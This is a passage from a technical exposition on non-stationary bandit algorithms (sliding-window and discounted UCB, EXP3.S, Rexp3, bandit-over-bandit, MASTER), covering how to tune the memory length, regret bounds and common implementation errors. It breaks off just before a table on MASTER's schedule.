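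Plain UCB did best at first but was slow to recover from the second breakpoint. Discounted UCB did almost as well as sliding-window UCB, and both wasted much less time at the breakpoints than EXP3.S and plain UCB.

A rough calculation that ignores the bonuses shows why. Suppose a learner has played arm 3 in every round from 3,000 to 5,000 and goes on playing it. The full average needs about 8,000 further rounds to fall to 0.5, as calculated in the first section. The windowed average needs about 970 and the discounted one about 640. The discounted average falls faster here because its memory was set to 400 rounds, a third of the window's 1,214. That window is almost three times as long as the paper's tuning formula gives for two breakpoints. The near-tie between the methods therefore reflects these two settings and doesn't isolate the effect of a sharp cut-off against a gradual one.

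The second problem has two arms. Arm 2's average reward is always 0.5, while arm 1's follows a cosine wave between 0.9 and 0.1, so the best arm changes repeatedly and the two are sometimes nearly equal. Over a full cycle, staying with either arm earns an average of 0.5 per round, and always choosing the better arm earns about 0.63. Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB performed almost the same, and plain UCB and EXP3.S both had larger regret. This is some evidence that the two methods also work when rewards change gradually, although the analysis covers only abrupt changes.

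Garivier and Moulines call these examples modest. Besson and colleagues ran a larger comparison with klUCB in place of UCB. klUCB is a refinement with tighter confidence bounds for rewards between 0 and 1. They tuned the window and the discount factor to the number of breakpoints. The table shows the average regret after 20,000 rounds. The first two problems have three arms and four breakpoints. The last column averages over many randomly generated problems with five arms and six breakpoints.

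| Method | One arm changes at each breakpoint | All arms change at each breakpoint | Random problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain klUCB | 998 | 541 | 515 |
| Sliding-window klUCB | 465 | 457 | 826 |
| Discounted klUCB | 581 | 591 | 1,022 |
| EXP3.S | 870 | 662 | 1,083 |

On the first problem, forgetting cuts the regret roughly in half. On the second, only the window beats plain klUCB, and only slightly. On the random problems, plain klUCB beats both the window and discounting. Besson and colleagues suggest that the best arm may never change in some of these problems, so forgetting only adds regret from trying poor arms again. They tuned using the number of breakpoints, which doesn't show whether the best arm changes. The window does better than discounting in every column, but again its memory was longer, about 445 rounds against 283 in the first two columns.

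### Common errors

Most mistakes in implementing these methods involve arms that haven't been played recently. These mistakes don't crash the program, but they make it adapt to changes late or not at all.

- *Counting the window in plays of each arm.* The window is the last τ rounds, whichever arms the learner played in them. Garivier and Moulines describe it in words as the "τ last plays", which is easy to misread, but their formula counts rounds. The documentation of SMPyBandits explicitly warns that its window counts steps and not draws of each arm. If each arm keeps its own last τ results, a neglected arm's record never ages. In the nine-round example, B's three failures would still fill its window, and the two arms would tie at 0.469.
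- *Discounting only the arm that was played.* This has the same effect. An arm that the learner last tried 5,000 rounds ago keeps its old count and its old, small bonus.
- *Giving an empty arm an index of 0.* Programmers sometimes do this to avoid the division by zero. It shuts the arm out for good, when the method needs the learner to try it next.
- *Dividing the discounted rewards by the ordinary count.* Arm A's average would come out as 1.25/6 ≈ 0.21 and would keep falling while the arm went unused.
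- *Leaving ln t in the bonus.* The logarithm should stop growing at ln τ, or at ln n for discounting. With τ = 100, ln t at round one million is three times ln τ, so the learner explores about three times as much as it should.
- *Using the current round in the sums.* Garivier and Moulines write the sums up to round t, but the learner has to choose before it sees the reward of round t. In practice the sums stop at t − 1, as they do in the version of Badia and colleagues.
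- *Forgetting the scale of the rewards.* For ratings from 0 to 100, B is 100. With B = 1 the bonus is negligible, and the learner hardly explores.
- *Confusing two discount factors.* In reinforcement learning, γ usually reduces the value of future rewards, while here it reduces the weight of past observations. The system of Badia and colleagues has both kinds of horizon. Each arm of its bandit comes with its own γ for future rewards, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and the window of 160 games separately determines how quickly the bandit forgets how well that arm did.

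## Setting the memory length when the drift rate is known

Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB each have one parameter to set, the discount factor γ or the window length τ. A designer who can quantify how fast the rewards change, either as a variation budget V or as a number of breakpoints S, can look for the memory length that minimizes the combined loss from remembering too little and remembering too much.

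### Noise against staleness

A longer window makes each average less noisy but more out of date.

To see the sizes, suppose the learner divides its plays evenly among the K arms and the variation spreads evenly over the T rounds. Each arm then has τ/K results in the window, so chance puts its average off by about √(K/τ). The true averages move by at most V/T per round, so the oldest results in the window are out of date by at most Vτ/T. The loss per round is therefore about

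√(K/τ) + Vτ/T.

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, prove that the estimate still holds, up to constants and logarithms, when a UCB learner divides its plays unevenly and the changes come unevenly. In any round, with high probability, every arm's windowed average differs from its true average by at most D plus that arm's bonus, where D is the total variation inside the current window.

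1. The best arm's true average is at most its index plus D.
2. The learner picked some arm c, so the index of c is at least as large as the best arm's index.
3. The index of c is at most its true average plus D plus twice its bonus.

Together they limit the loss in that round to 2D plus twice the bonus of c. The learner doesn't need to know D to run the algorithm, because adding D to every index wouldn't change its choices. Only the designer needs to know V, to set τ.

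A change between two consecutive rounds falls inside at most τ windows, so the values of D over all rounds add up to at most τV, whether the changes come steadily or all at once. The bonuses shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of plays in the window. If we split the horizon into blocks of τ rounds, the bonuses of an arm played n times in a block add up to at most about 2√n, ignoring the logarithm. The sum over K arms is largest when they share the block equally, which gives 2√(Kτ). Over T/τ blocks, the total is at most about 2T√(K/τ). Dividing both totals by T gives the two terms of the rough estimate.

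The terms are equal when τ^(3/2) = √K · T/V, which means

τ = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3).

Each term is then (KV/T)^(1/3) per round, or (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) over the whole horizon. No learner can achieve a better rate for a variation budget V, so a plain window achieves the best possible rate when the designer knows V.

For three arms, T = 10,000 and V = 1, the window is 669 rounds. Multiplying the variation budget by eight cuts the window to a quarter of that, 167 rounds. The number of arms matters less, since going from 3 arms to 24 only doubles the window. If V is below √(K/T), which is about 0.017 here, the formula gives a window longer than the horizon, and the learner may as well keep all past observations and run plain UCB.

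For discounting, the usual conversion 1/(1−γ) = τ gives γ = 1 − K^(−1/3) · (V/T)^(2/3), or about 0.9985 in the example with V = 1. Wei and Srivastava tune a discounted UCB for a variation budget and prove that its regret is close to the best possible rate. Their windowed and restarting methods attain that rate up to a constant factor. Engineers face a similar tradeoff when they discount old human comparisons to train a language model.

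### How much the constant matters

Setting the two terms equal gives the order of the best window, but their sum, √(K/τ) + Vτ/T, is smallest at a window 0.63 times as long, or 422 rounds in the example. The sum is about 5% lower there.

The constants in published proofs change the best memory length much more. Wei and Srivastava analyse an algorithm that discards all its data every τ rounds and runs a refined UCB in between. Suppose the averages move by v in total between two restarts. The proof allows for playing any arm that was within 2v of the best one at a reference moment, and the reference itself can be off by v, so drift adds at most 3v to the regret per round. Learning from scratch adds at most 49√(Kτ) per restart. The total bound is 3τV + 49T√(K/τ), which is smallest when τ is about four times K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), although their algorithm uses the formula without the factor of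 four. With the constants of Cheung and colleagues for yes-or-no rewards, the best window for the example is about 2.2 times the formula.

Three ways of doing the same calculation put the best window between about 420 and 2,700 rounds. The theory is reliable about how the window should grow with T, K and 1/V, but a designer has to set the constant factor by simulation. The guarantees mean little at this horizon because, with the constants of Cheung and colleagues, the bound for τ = 669 is about 9,900, and even a learner that picked the worst arm every time could lose at most 10,000.

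### Choosing the window for breakpoints

If the rewards jump S times and stay fixed in between, old results become useless all at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines prove that sliding-window UCB plays any given arm, in rounds when another arm is better, at most

C · (T/τ) ln τ + τS + (ln τ)²

times on average. C is about 4ξ/gap² plus a small constant, where the gap is the smallest that the arm ever has while it is not the best.

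The first term counts the plays the learner must repeat because the window drops old rewards. An arm's bonus falls to half of its gap only after 4ξ ln τ / gap² plays, and the learner has to repeat these about T/τ times as they leave the window. The second term covers the τ rounds after each breakpoint, when the window mixes old and new rewards. The proof assumes a suboptimal arm is played in all of these rounds, which is pessimistic, since the learner often recovers before the old rewards have left the window. The last term is small and covers chance errors while the window fills for the first time.

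Balancing the first two terms gives the window that Garivier and Moulines recommend,

τ = 2√(T ln T / S).

The 2 is the square root of the 4 in C. The formula drops ξ and the gap, presumably because a designer rarely knows the gap in advance.

The bound for discounted UCB has the same shape with 1/(1−γ) in place of τ, except that both terms carry a logarithm. The proof has to wait longer after each breakpoint for the old rewards to fade. Because the same logarithm multiplies both terms, it cancels in the balance, and the recommended value is

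γ = 1 − ¼√(S/T).

With T = 10,000 rounds and S = 2 breakpoints, the window is 429 rounds and γ is about 0.9965, a memory of about 283 rounds. Four times as many breakpoints would halve these lengths to 215 and 141 rounds. Although the discounted memory is shorter, the proof counts about 1,700 rounds after each breakpoint as lost for discounting, compared with 429 for the window. This is why the regret bound is of order √(ST) · ln T for discounted UCB and √(ST ln T) for sliding-window UCB. The formulas for the window and γ both require knowing T and S in advance, as Besson and colleagues point out.

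Leaving the gap out of the formulas has two practical consequences. The first is that the memory lengths depend on the units of reward. In the general version, both lengths grow in proportion to B, the largest possible reward. If a service records ratings from 0 to 100 and sets B = 100, the window for the example becomes 42,900 rounds, although the problem is the same. Including the gap would cancel the change of units, because the gap is also 100 times as large. The designer should therefore rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1 before using either formula.

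The other consequence is that the formula tends to give short windows. Keeping ξ and the gap in the formula would multiply τ by √ξ/gap. This factor is about 7.7 for ξ = 0.6 and a gap of 0.1, the smallest gap of arm 3 in the three-arm simulation of Garivier and Moulines. The bound for that arm at τ = 429 is about 35,000 plays in 10,000 rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

A designer who doesn't want to assume anything about the gaps can use the variation formula instead. Each breakpoint moves an average by at most 1, so S breakpoints need a variation budget of at most S, which gives a window of K^(1/3) · (T/S)^(2/3). For two breakpoints this is 422 rounds at T = 10,000, almost the same as the previous formula gives, but at T = 1,000,000 it is about 9,100, compared with 5,300. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) derives a worst-case bound of order S^(1/3)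 · T^(2/3) for the sliding window, whereas the bound of Garivier and Moulines depends on the smallest gap. No fixed window can reach the √T rate on every problem with one breakpoint.

The four histories from the comparison of measures, each with three arms and 10,000 rounds, show how far apart the two formulas can be.

| History | S | V | Window from S | Window from V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump and return | 2 | 1 | 429 | 669 |
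| Moving loser | 999 | 499.5 | 19 | 11 |
| Slow drift | 9,999 | 0.2 | 6 | 1,957 |
| Short bursts | 20 | 10 | 136 | 144 |

In the slow drift, where S counts every tiny step, a window of six rounds would hold about two results per arm, too few to tell 0.5 from 0.4. For the moving loser, both windows are far too short, because a learner that kept all its data would easily find the best arm. Both formulas count movement in any arm, so a designer who knows that the movement is harmless should ignore the formulas.

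### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the designer misjudges V or S and uses a window x times as long as the balanced one. Under steady drift, this multiplies the noise term by 1/√x and the staleness term by x, so the whole bound is multiplied by (1/√x + x)/2. Under breakpoints, the factor is (1/x + x)/2 if we treat the logarithm as a constant.

| Window compared with the balanced one | Bound under steady drift | Bound under breakpoints |
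|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 2.03 | 8.03 |
| 1/4 | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| 1/2 | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.13 |
| 16 | 8.13 | 8.03 |

With breakpoints, a window four times too long and one four times too short raise the regret bound by about the same factor, though the short one looks somewhat better if the logarithm changes with the window. Under steady drift, the long window multiplies the bound by 2.25 and the short one by only 1.13, because the error from stale data grows in proportion to the window, while the error from noise falls only with its square root.

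These figures are ratios of upper bounds, not measured losses. They are also measured from the balanced window, which for drift isn't quite the minimum of the sum. Measured from the true minimum, a window four times too long multiplies the bound by 1.67 and one four times too short by 1.42, whatever the constants. The two errors still differ, but by much less. With the constants of Wei and Srivastava, a restart interval four times the formula's lowers the bound by about 30%. Garivier and Moulines used a window of 1,214 rounds in their simulation, 2.8 times the recommended length. By the table, this would be roughly a 60% loss, but they had tuned the window for roughly optimal performance.

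An error in the estimated amount of change causes a proportionally smaller error in the window. Under drift, the window depends on V^(2/3), so it is four times too long only if V is eight times the designer's guess. With breakpoints, the same window error requires S to be 16 times the guess. Estimating the rate of change to within a factor of two is therefore usually good enough. The window for drift is then off by a factor of at most 1.6, and the bound rises by at most about 20%.

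Ignoring V is more dangerous. Cheung and colleagues consider a designer who doesn't know V and sets τ = K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), the right window for V = 1. The regret bound is then of order K^(1/3) · V · T^(2/3), so it grows in proportion to V instead of its cube root, and it gives no useful guarantee once V reaches about T^(1/3). For three arms and 10,000 rounds, this window is 669 rounds. If the true V is 20, the staleness term alone is about 13,400, more than the number of rounds. The correct window of 91 rounds would reduce the sum of the two terms to about 3,600.

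### Change that never stops

The formulas so far assume a fixed total amount of change, V or S, over a horizon T. In many applications, however, change continues for as long as the system runs. For example, the tastes of people who use a question-answering service may shift a few times every year.

Suppose breakpoints come at a constant rate r per round, so that S = rT. The earlier lower bound √(SKT) then becomes T√(rK), which is proportional to T. Changes keep coming, and the learner loses reward while discovering each one, so no learner can avoid a constant loss per round and the aim is to make that constant small.

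For this case, Garivier and Moulines recommend τ = 2√(ln(1/r)/r) and γ = 1 − ¼√r, again for rewards between 0 and 1. Neither depends on T. With one breakpoint every 5,000 rounds on average (r = 1/5,000), the window is about 413 rounds, close to the 429 for two breakpoints in 10,000, and γ is 0.9965 as before. The bound on the number of wrong plays per round is of order √(r ln(1/r)), or about 0.04 without the constants. If breakpoints are ten times less frequent, that figure falls to about 0.015 and the window grows to about 1,470 rounds.

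*Unimodal Bandits* (2014) studies a windowed version of klUCB under steady drift, where each arm's true average moves by at most σ per round. With a window of τ rounds, the bias of a windowed average is at most στ, since the oldest result in the window is τ rounds old. Two such errors in opposite directions can reverse the order of two arms whose true averages differ by less than 2στ, so the paper's bound on regret per round applies only to larger gaps. A separate term counts rounds with smaller gaps, which add little regret because the arms are almost equally good.

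With σ in place of V/T, the balanced window is K^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) and the loss per round is about 2(Kσ)^(1/3). Suppose the service with three answer styles answers 10,000 questions a month, and the share of users who like a given style can drift by five percentage points a month. Then σ is 0.000005, and the window is about 4,900 rounds, or 15 days of traffic. The two error terms add up to about 0.05 per round, so the service can't reliably rank styles that are within about five points of each other. The loss would halve if the drift were eight times slower.

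If traffic grows to 100,000 questions a month while users' tastes change as fast as before, the drift per round falls to a tenth of what it was. The window grows to about 22,900 rounds, but that is only about seven days of traffic. A busier service should therefore use a window with more rounds but fewer days, because it needs less old data to reduce noise. A designer who copies a window from another system should check how many rounds per day that system had, as well as how fast its users' tastes changed.

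### When nobody knows the horizon

With a fixed number of breakpoints, the recommended memory length depends on the horizon T, but a running system often has no planned end. The standard remedy is the *doubling trick*. The learner guesses a short horizon and sets its memory length accordingly. Each time it reaches the end of the guessed horizon, it doubles the guess and recomputes the memory length.

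Garivier and Moulines describe this for discounted UCB when the number of breakpoints grows no faster than T^β, for a known β between 0 and 1. In the rounds from 2^k up to 2^(k+1), the learner uses

γ = 1 − ¼ · (2^k)^((β−1)/2).

If the number of breakpoints stays bounded, β is 0 and the memory is 4 · √(2^k) rounds. It is 128 rounds at round 1,024, 256 at round 4,096 and 512 at round 16,384, so the memory grows as the run gets longer and changes become less frequent on average.

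If the learner also restarts at every doubling, not knowing T in advance makes the regret bound at most about 3.4 times as large. The regret on a block of n rounds is then of order √n, up to the logarithm and the dependence on S. Each block is twice as long as the one before, so its bound is about 1.4 times as large, and the bounds for all the blocks add up to at most about 3.4 times the bound for the last. The last block is no longer than the whole run, so its bound is no larger than the bound for a learner designed with T known from the start.

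To use the trick, the designer still needs to know how the number of breakpoints grows. If it grows in proportion to the length of the run, β is 1 and the exponent in the formula is 0. The designer then sets the same γ for every block from the rate r, as when change never stops, and doesn't need to know the horizon.

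## What the best fixed window still loses

Suppose a designer knows the horizon T and also knows that there will be at most one breakpoint. Sliding-window UCB still falls well short of the best achievable regret, whatever window the designer picks. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for every window τ between K and T there is a problem with at most one breakpoint on which the algorithm's regret is at least

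(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)}.

The best achievable regret on such problems is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses one problem where short windows perform poorly and another where long windows do. Both have noiseless rewards, and the algorithm uses the bonus √(2 ln τ / N), which corresponds to ξ = 2.

### Short windows and relearning

In the problem for short windows, arm 1 always gives a reward of Δ and every other arm always gives 0. UCB sets its bonuses as if rewards were noisy, so a worse arm's index stays below arm 1's only while the window holds enough trials of the worse arm to keep its bonus small. When one of those trials leaves the window, the bonus rises and the learner plays the arm again.

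To see how often this happens, suppose that poor arms took less than 15% of the last τ rounds.

1. Arm 1 has more than 0.85τ plays in the window, so its bonus is below √(2 ln τ / (0.85τ)).
2. The K−1 poor arms share fewer than 0.15τ plays. At least one of them has fewer than 0.15τ/(K−1), so its bonus is above √(2(K−1) ln τ / (0.15τ)).
3. If Δ is at most about 1.5 · √(2(K−1) ln τ / τ), the difference between the two bonuses is larger than Δ, and the learner does not play arm 1.

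The learner therefore plays arm 1 only when poor arms make up at least 15% of the window. Each play of a poor arm stays in the window for τ rounds, so it can count toward at most τ plays of arm 1. Over the whole run, the learner must play poor arms at least 0.15 times for every play of arm 1, which is about 13% of all rounds once the window has filled. Each of these plays adds Δ to the regret, which is then of order T√(K ln τ / τ). Mendelson and Tadmor get the same order for windows close to T by counting the poor plays while the window is still filling.

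The loss depends on the gap Δ and is greatest when Δ is about as large as the bonuses. When Δ is larger, the learner needs only about 2 ln τ / Δ² trials of each poor arm per window, losing about 2 ln τ / Δ on each arm. When Δ is much smaller, the learner plays poor arms often but loses little each time.

### Long windows and the lock

The bandit problem used against long windows has the same structure as the one on which full-history UCB fails, with an opening phase of about 2.75 ln τ unrewarded trials per arm. After the breakpoint, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the others give δ, the size of the bonus at that moment. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of a poor arm, it again gets stuck on that arm. Changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't help, because the reward of 1 can be assigned to whichever arm the rule is least likely to pick.

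With a window, the learner stays locked onto the worse arm at least until the old zeros start to leave the window, after round τ. It loses 1−δ per round until then, and Mendelson and Tadmor show that the total loss is more than τ/42.

The trap requires a window comfortably longer than the opening phase. With a shorter window, the damaging gap in the unchanging problem is so large that relearning alone causes more than T/20 regret.

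### Balancing the two losses

Without constants, relearning costs T√(K ln T)/√τ and the lock costs τ. (Writing ln T for ln τ changes only the constant when τ is at least √T. For shorter windows, relearning already costs at least order T^(3/4).) The two are equal when

τ^(3/2) = T√(K ln T), or τ = (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

and each loss is then also (K ln T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). A shorter window makes relearning more expensive, and a longer one makes the lock last longer.

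The table gives rough values for three arms and a million rounds. For each window, it uses the most damaging gap and opening phase instead of the ones that simplify the proof.

| Window τ | Most damaging gap | Loss with no change | Loss with one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.185 | 49,000 | 300 |
| 7,434 | 0.077 | 21,000 | 3,300 |
| 24,000 | 0.046 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.024 | 6,400 | 56,000 |

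The best window here is about 24,000 rounds. The theorem itself guarantees a loss of only about 1,700, so its constant is loose.

The exponent 2/3 also appears in the rate for a variation budget of V = 1, which covers every problem with one breakpoint. A window is order-optimal for that budget but does no better on the much easier problems where the rewards jump only once.

### Why the older guarantee is also true

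Garivier and Moulines proved a bound of order √(ST ln T) for the same algorithm. This bound is consistent with the theorem because the two results make different assumptions about the gap.

Their bound is *gap-dependent*. It limits the number of wrong plays by a formula that contains 1/gap², and the rate √(ST ln T) applies when the gap stays fixed as T grows. The bound of Mendelson and Tadmor is *gap-free*, so the problem, including its gap, can be different for every T and τ. The most damaging gap shrinks as the window grows.

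With three arms and the window 2√(T ln T), which Garivier and Moulines recommend for one breakpoint, raising T from one million to 100 million increases the relearning loss at a gap of 0.3 from about 12,000 to 159,000. That is roughly 13-fold, compared with 10-fold for a pure √T rate. The loss at the most damaging gap rises 33-fold, from about 21,000 to 680,000, while that gap falls from 0.077 to 0.026. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case regret for this window is at least of order √K · T^(3/4) · (ln T)^(1/4), capped at a fixed fraction of T.

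The gap-dependent bound is informative if the arms clearly differ. If two arms, such as two answer styles, might be almost equally good, the gap-free bound is safer, because the 1/gap² in the gap-dependent bound can make it larger than the horizon.

### How EXP3.S avoids both losses

EXP3.S comes from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), which makes no statistical assumptions about the rewards. The learner keeps a weight for each arm, initially 1, and repeats four steps.

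1. With a small probability g, pick an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise pick one with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Divide the reward by the probability of having picked that arm, and count 0 for every other arm. An arm with probability 0.1 gets ten times its reward in a tenth of the rounds, so the estimate is right on average.
3. Multiply the arm's weight by exp(g × estimate / K).
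4. Add a tiny fraction of the total weight, of order 1/T, in equal shares to all the arms.

The original EXP3 has only the first three steps, so an arm that does badly for a long time can end up with such a small relative weight that it takes very long to recover. The sharing step keeps every arm's weight from falling much below 1/(KT) of the total, so after a change, the new best arm's weight has to grow by a factor of only about KT relative to the others.

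The time this takes depends on the gap, but the loss does not. If the new best arm is better by Δ, the logarithm of its relative weight grows by about gΔ/K per round, so catching up takes about K ln(KT) / (gΔ) rounds. Each of them costs Δ, which gives a loss of K ln(KT) / g per change whatever the gap. Exploration adds a loss of order gT. Setting g to balance the two gives the bound that Garivier and Moulines quote,

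2√(e−1) · √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)).

For three arms, a million rounds and one change, g is about 0.0055 and the bound is about 19,000. The method needs S and T in advance to set g, as the window formulas do, but its S only has to count changes in which arm is best.

A window keeps each result for τ rounds and then deletes it, whether or not later results contradict it. EXP3.S doesn't discard evidence on a fixed schedule.

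EXP3.S's better rate matters only over long horizons. With the theorem's constant of 1/20, the lower bound for sliding-window UCB exceeds the EXP3.S guarantee for three arms only after about 2.6 trillion rounds. With the sharper losses behind the table, this happens after a little over ten million. At 10,000 rounds, a window of 1,350 loses about 430 on each of the two constructions, while the EXP3.S guarantee for one change is about 1,640. This fits the 10,000-round simulations of Garivier and Moulines, in which the window beat EXP3.S on both problems.

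### Restarting on a schedule

Besbes and colleagues take a simpler approach with Rexp3. It runs ordinary EXP3, without the sharing step, and resets all the weights to 1 every H rounds, where

H = (K ln K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3).

Within a batch of H rounds, EXP3 loses at most order √(KH ln K) compared with the best single arm for that batch. Drift within batches adds at most 2HV over all T rounds, by the same argument that earlier turned a bound against switching sequences into one that depends on V. The total is of order T√(K ln K / H) + HV, which has the same form as the sliding-window bound, and choosing H to balance the two terms again gives (KV ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The argument works for any algorithm whose regret against the best fixed arm is of order √T.

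For three arms, a million rounds and V = 1, Rexp3 restarts about every 14,900 rounds. If the rewards never change, it learns the same ranking 68 times. Any method that discards all its data on a fixed schedule incurs regret from this relearning, which can be of order √(KH) per batch of H rounds.

Besbes and colleagues simulated Rexp3 on two arms whose average rewards vary smoothly, so that each arm is better at different times, with V = 3. They ran horizons from 3,000 to 40,000 rounds with 20,000 repetitions each, and regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). The learner followed the changes quickly but never stopped trying the worse arm. When they let V grow as 3T^β, the measured exponents exceeded the predicted (2+β)/3 for every β, by up to about 0.09. At β = 0.5, for example, the exponent was 0.92 and the prediction was 0.83. Rexp3 does not use the smoothness of the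 changes. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) reports experiments on synthetic and real data in which a policy designed for smooth changes consistently did better than Rexp3.

Another option is to restart only after detecting a change, which avoids most of the relearning when changes are rare.

### What the theorem leaves open

Mendelson and Tadmor's lower bound covers the sliding window but not discounted UCB. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* had derived a gap-free upper bound of order K^(2/3) · S^(1/3) · T^(2/3) for the window and noted that the same arguments work for discounting, but that a lower bound was missing. The relearning argument should carry over to discounting, since a discounted learner also has to keep replaying poor arms. The lock would need a new proof, because old zeros fade gradually and the bonuses of neglected arms grow exponentially.

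The theorem also has K^(1/3) where that upper bound has K^(2/3), and Mendelson and Tadmor do not resolve the difference. For a single breakpoint, V is at most 1, so the drift argument from the previous section gives an upper bound of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithms. This suggests that K^(1/3) is correct.

Mendelson and Tadmor claim a bound only for a single breakpoint. If a problem could reset the trap after each of several changes, the lock would add about Sτ to the regret in total, and the balance would give (KS)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). That would match the upper bound from the drift argument, but it is a conjecture.

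It is also unclear how often such losses occur in practice. The lock is as artificial as the trap for full-history UCB, and the poor arm's initial lead is so small that ordinary noise would often reverse it. Relearning causes losses even without a contrived setup. Suppose a service with three answer styles has a window of 7,434 rounds, and its best style satisfies about eight more users in a hundred than either of the others. Even if tastes never change, the learner will give about a quarter of its answers in the two worse styles for as long as the service runs.

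## Learning the memory length when the drift rate is unknown

The window formulas need V or S, which a designer rarely knows in advance because both depend on future changes. Cheung and colleagues instead let a second bandit algorithm choose the window. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, run copies of one learner over many timescales and restart all of them when the rewards no longer fit a stationary problem.

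### A second bandit that picks the window

In Cheung and colleagues' *bandit over bandit* method, the lower bandit uses sliding-window UCB to choose among the K arms, and the upper bandit chooses the window length.

1. Cut the horizon into blocks of H = √(KT) rounds.
2. Make a list of windows between 1 and H, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With m = ln H, rounded up, the list is H^(0/m), H^(1/m), …, H^(m/m), each rounded down.
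3. At the start of every block, draw a window from the list with EXP3, the weight-based algorithm from the previous section. Delete all data and run sliding-window UCB with that window until the block ends.
4. Add up the rewards from the block, rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1, and give it to EXP3 as the reward for that window.

With three arms and T = 10,000, H is 173 and m is 6. The list is 1, 2, 5, 13, 31, 73 and 173, and there are 58 blocks, the last of which has 139 rounds.

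Neighbouring windows differ in length by a factor of about 2.4, so the list has one close to any target up to 173 rounds. The two shortest, of one and two rounds, are useless here because they always leave at least one of the three arms without results.

To rescale the total in step 4, Cheung and colleagues divide it by 2H plus an allowance for noise and add 1/2, because they allow negative rewards. For yes-or-no feedback, this divisor is about 414, so ten more helpful answers in a block raise the score by only 0.024. Dividing by 173 would raise it by 0.058 and let EXP3 learn faster.

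The guarantee depends on restarting sliding-window UCB in every block, even though this discards data. EXP3 assumes that the reward for a choice does not depend on earlier choices. If sliding-window UCB kept its data from one block to the next, how well a window of 73 performed would depend on which arms the algorithm had tried under the previous window. After a restart, the expected reward for a window depends only on that window and on the arms' rewards during the block.

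### When the extra cost dominates

The block length balances two losses. Shorter blocks force the learner to relearn the arms more often, which costs about T√(K/H). Longer blocks give EXP3 fewer and larger decisions, and learning which window is best then costs about √(HT), leaving out logarithms. The two are equal at H = √(KT), where each is K^(1/4) · T^(3/4). The regret is therefore at most of order

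(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + K^(1/4) · T^(3/4),

up to logarithms. The first term is the best possible rate for a known V. The second is larger when V is below (T/K)^(1/4), which is 7.6 in the example and 24 at a million rounds. The ideal window is longer than a block for exactly these values of V, so the list doesn't contain it. For V = 1 the ideal window is 669 rounds, and the longest available one is 173.

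The next table compares three designers for three arms and 10,000 rounds. The first knows V, the second assumes V = 1 and uses a window of 669, and the third uses bandit over bandit. Each figure is the sum of the noise, staleness and window-learning terms without constants or logarithms, so the figures are meaningful only relative to each other.

| True V | Window set for the true V | Window fixed at 669 | Bandit over bandit |
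|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 670 | 2,600 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 2,300 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 20 | 3,600 | over 10,000 | 4,800 |
| 50 | 4,900 | over 10,000 | 6,000 |

Bandit over bandit beats the fixed guess once V is above about 4. It protects against fast change but adds extra regret, which is largest when nothing changes. At V = 1, its regret bound exceeds the best rate by a factor of (T/K)^(1/12), which is only about 2 at 10,000 rounds and 2.9 at a million.

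The actual extra regret from not knowing the drift rate may be higher at this horizon, because EXP3 has only 58 blocks to compare seven windows. Its recommended setting picks a window uniformly at random in 37% of the blocks, or about three times per window. The standard EXP3 guarantee for 58 decisions and seven options limits regret only to 74 blocks' worth of reward, which is more than the whole run can earn. The bound for three arms doesn't drop below the reward available in the whole run until about 26,000 rounds.

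Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, simulated two arms whose average rewards follow opposite sine waves, over horizons from 30,000 to 240,000 rounds. When V grew like T^(1/3) and the algorithms were not given V, bandit over bandit had much smaller regret than sliding-window UCB. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a yes-or-no reward that averages 0.5, so a block's total reward was a more reliable score than it would be for a service that learns from clicks.

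The upper bandit also competes only with the best fixed window in its list, and a fixed window can have regret of order T^(2/3) on a problem with a single breakpoint. To reach the √(SKT) rate, a learner has to change its memory length when the rewards change.

### MASTER's schedule

Daniely and colleagues run copies of a learning algorithm on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and all the copies learn from the same data. With bandit feedback, only one copy can choose the arm in each round, which leaves fewer rounds for the others. MASTER deals with this by starting short copies at random and only rarely.

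MASTER copies a learner called the *base algorithm*. This can be any algorithm that produces an optimistic estimate of the best average reward in each round and has a known regret bound for stationary problems. For UCB, the estimate is the largest index. Let ρ(L) be the base algorithm's regret bound per round over L stationary rounds, which is about √(K/L) for UCB.

MASTER works in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. In a block of n rounds, it does the following.

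1. For every length L = n, n/2, n/4, …, 1, divide the block into n/L slots of L rounds.
2. For each slot, schedule a new copy of the base algorithm with probability ρ(n)/ρ(L), which is √(L/n) for UCB.
3. In each round, let the shortest copy whose slot covers that round choose the arm and learn from the reward. All the longer copies pause with their data intact and resume when the shorter ones have finished.

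Wei and Luo illustrate this with a block of 16 rounds, in which the coin flips produce one copy of length 16, none of length eight, two of length four, two of length two and five of length one. The longest copy acts in the first round, pauses for eight rounds while shorter copies act, and then continues for three more rounds as if it had not paused.

The probabilities make every timescale add the same amount of regret. Here are the figures for some of the 13 lengths in a block of 4,096 rounds with three arms.

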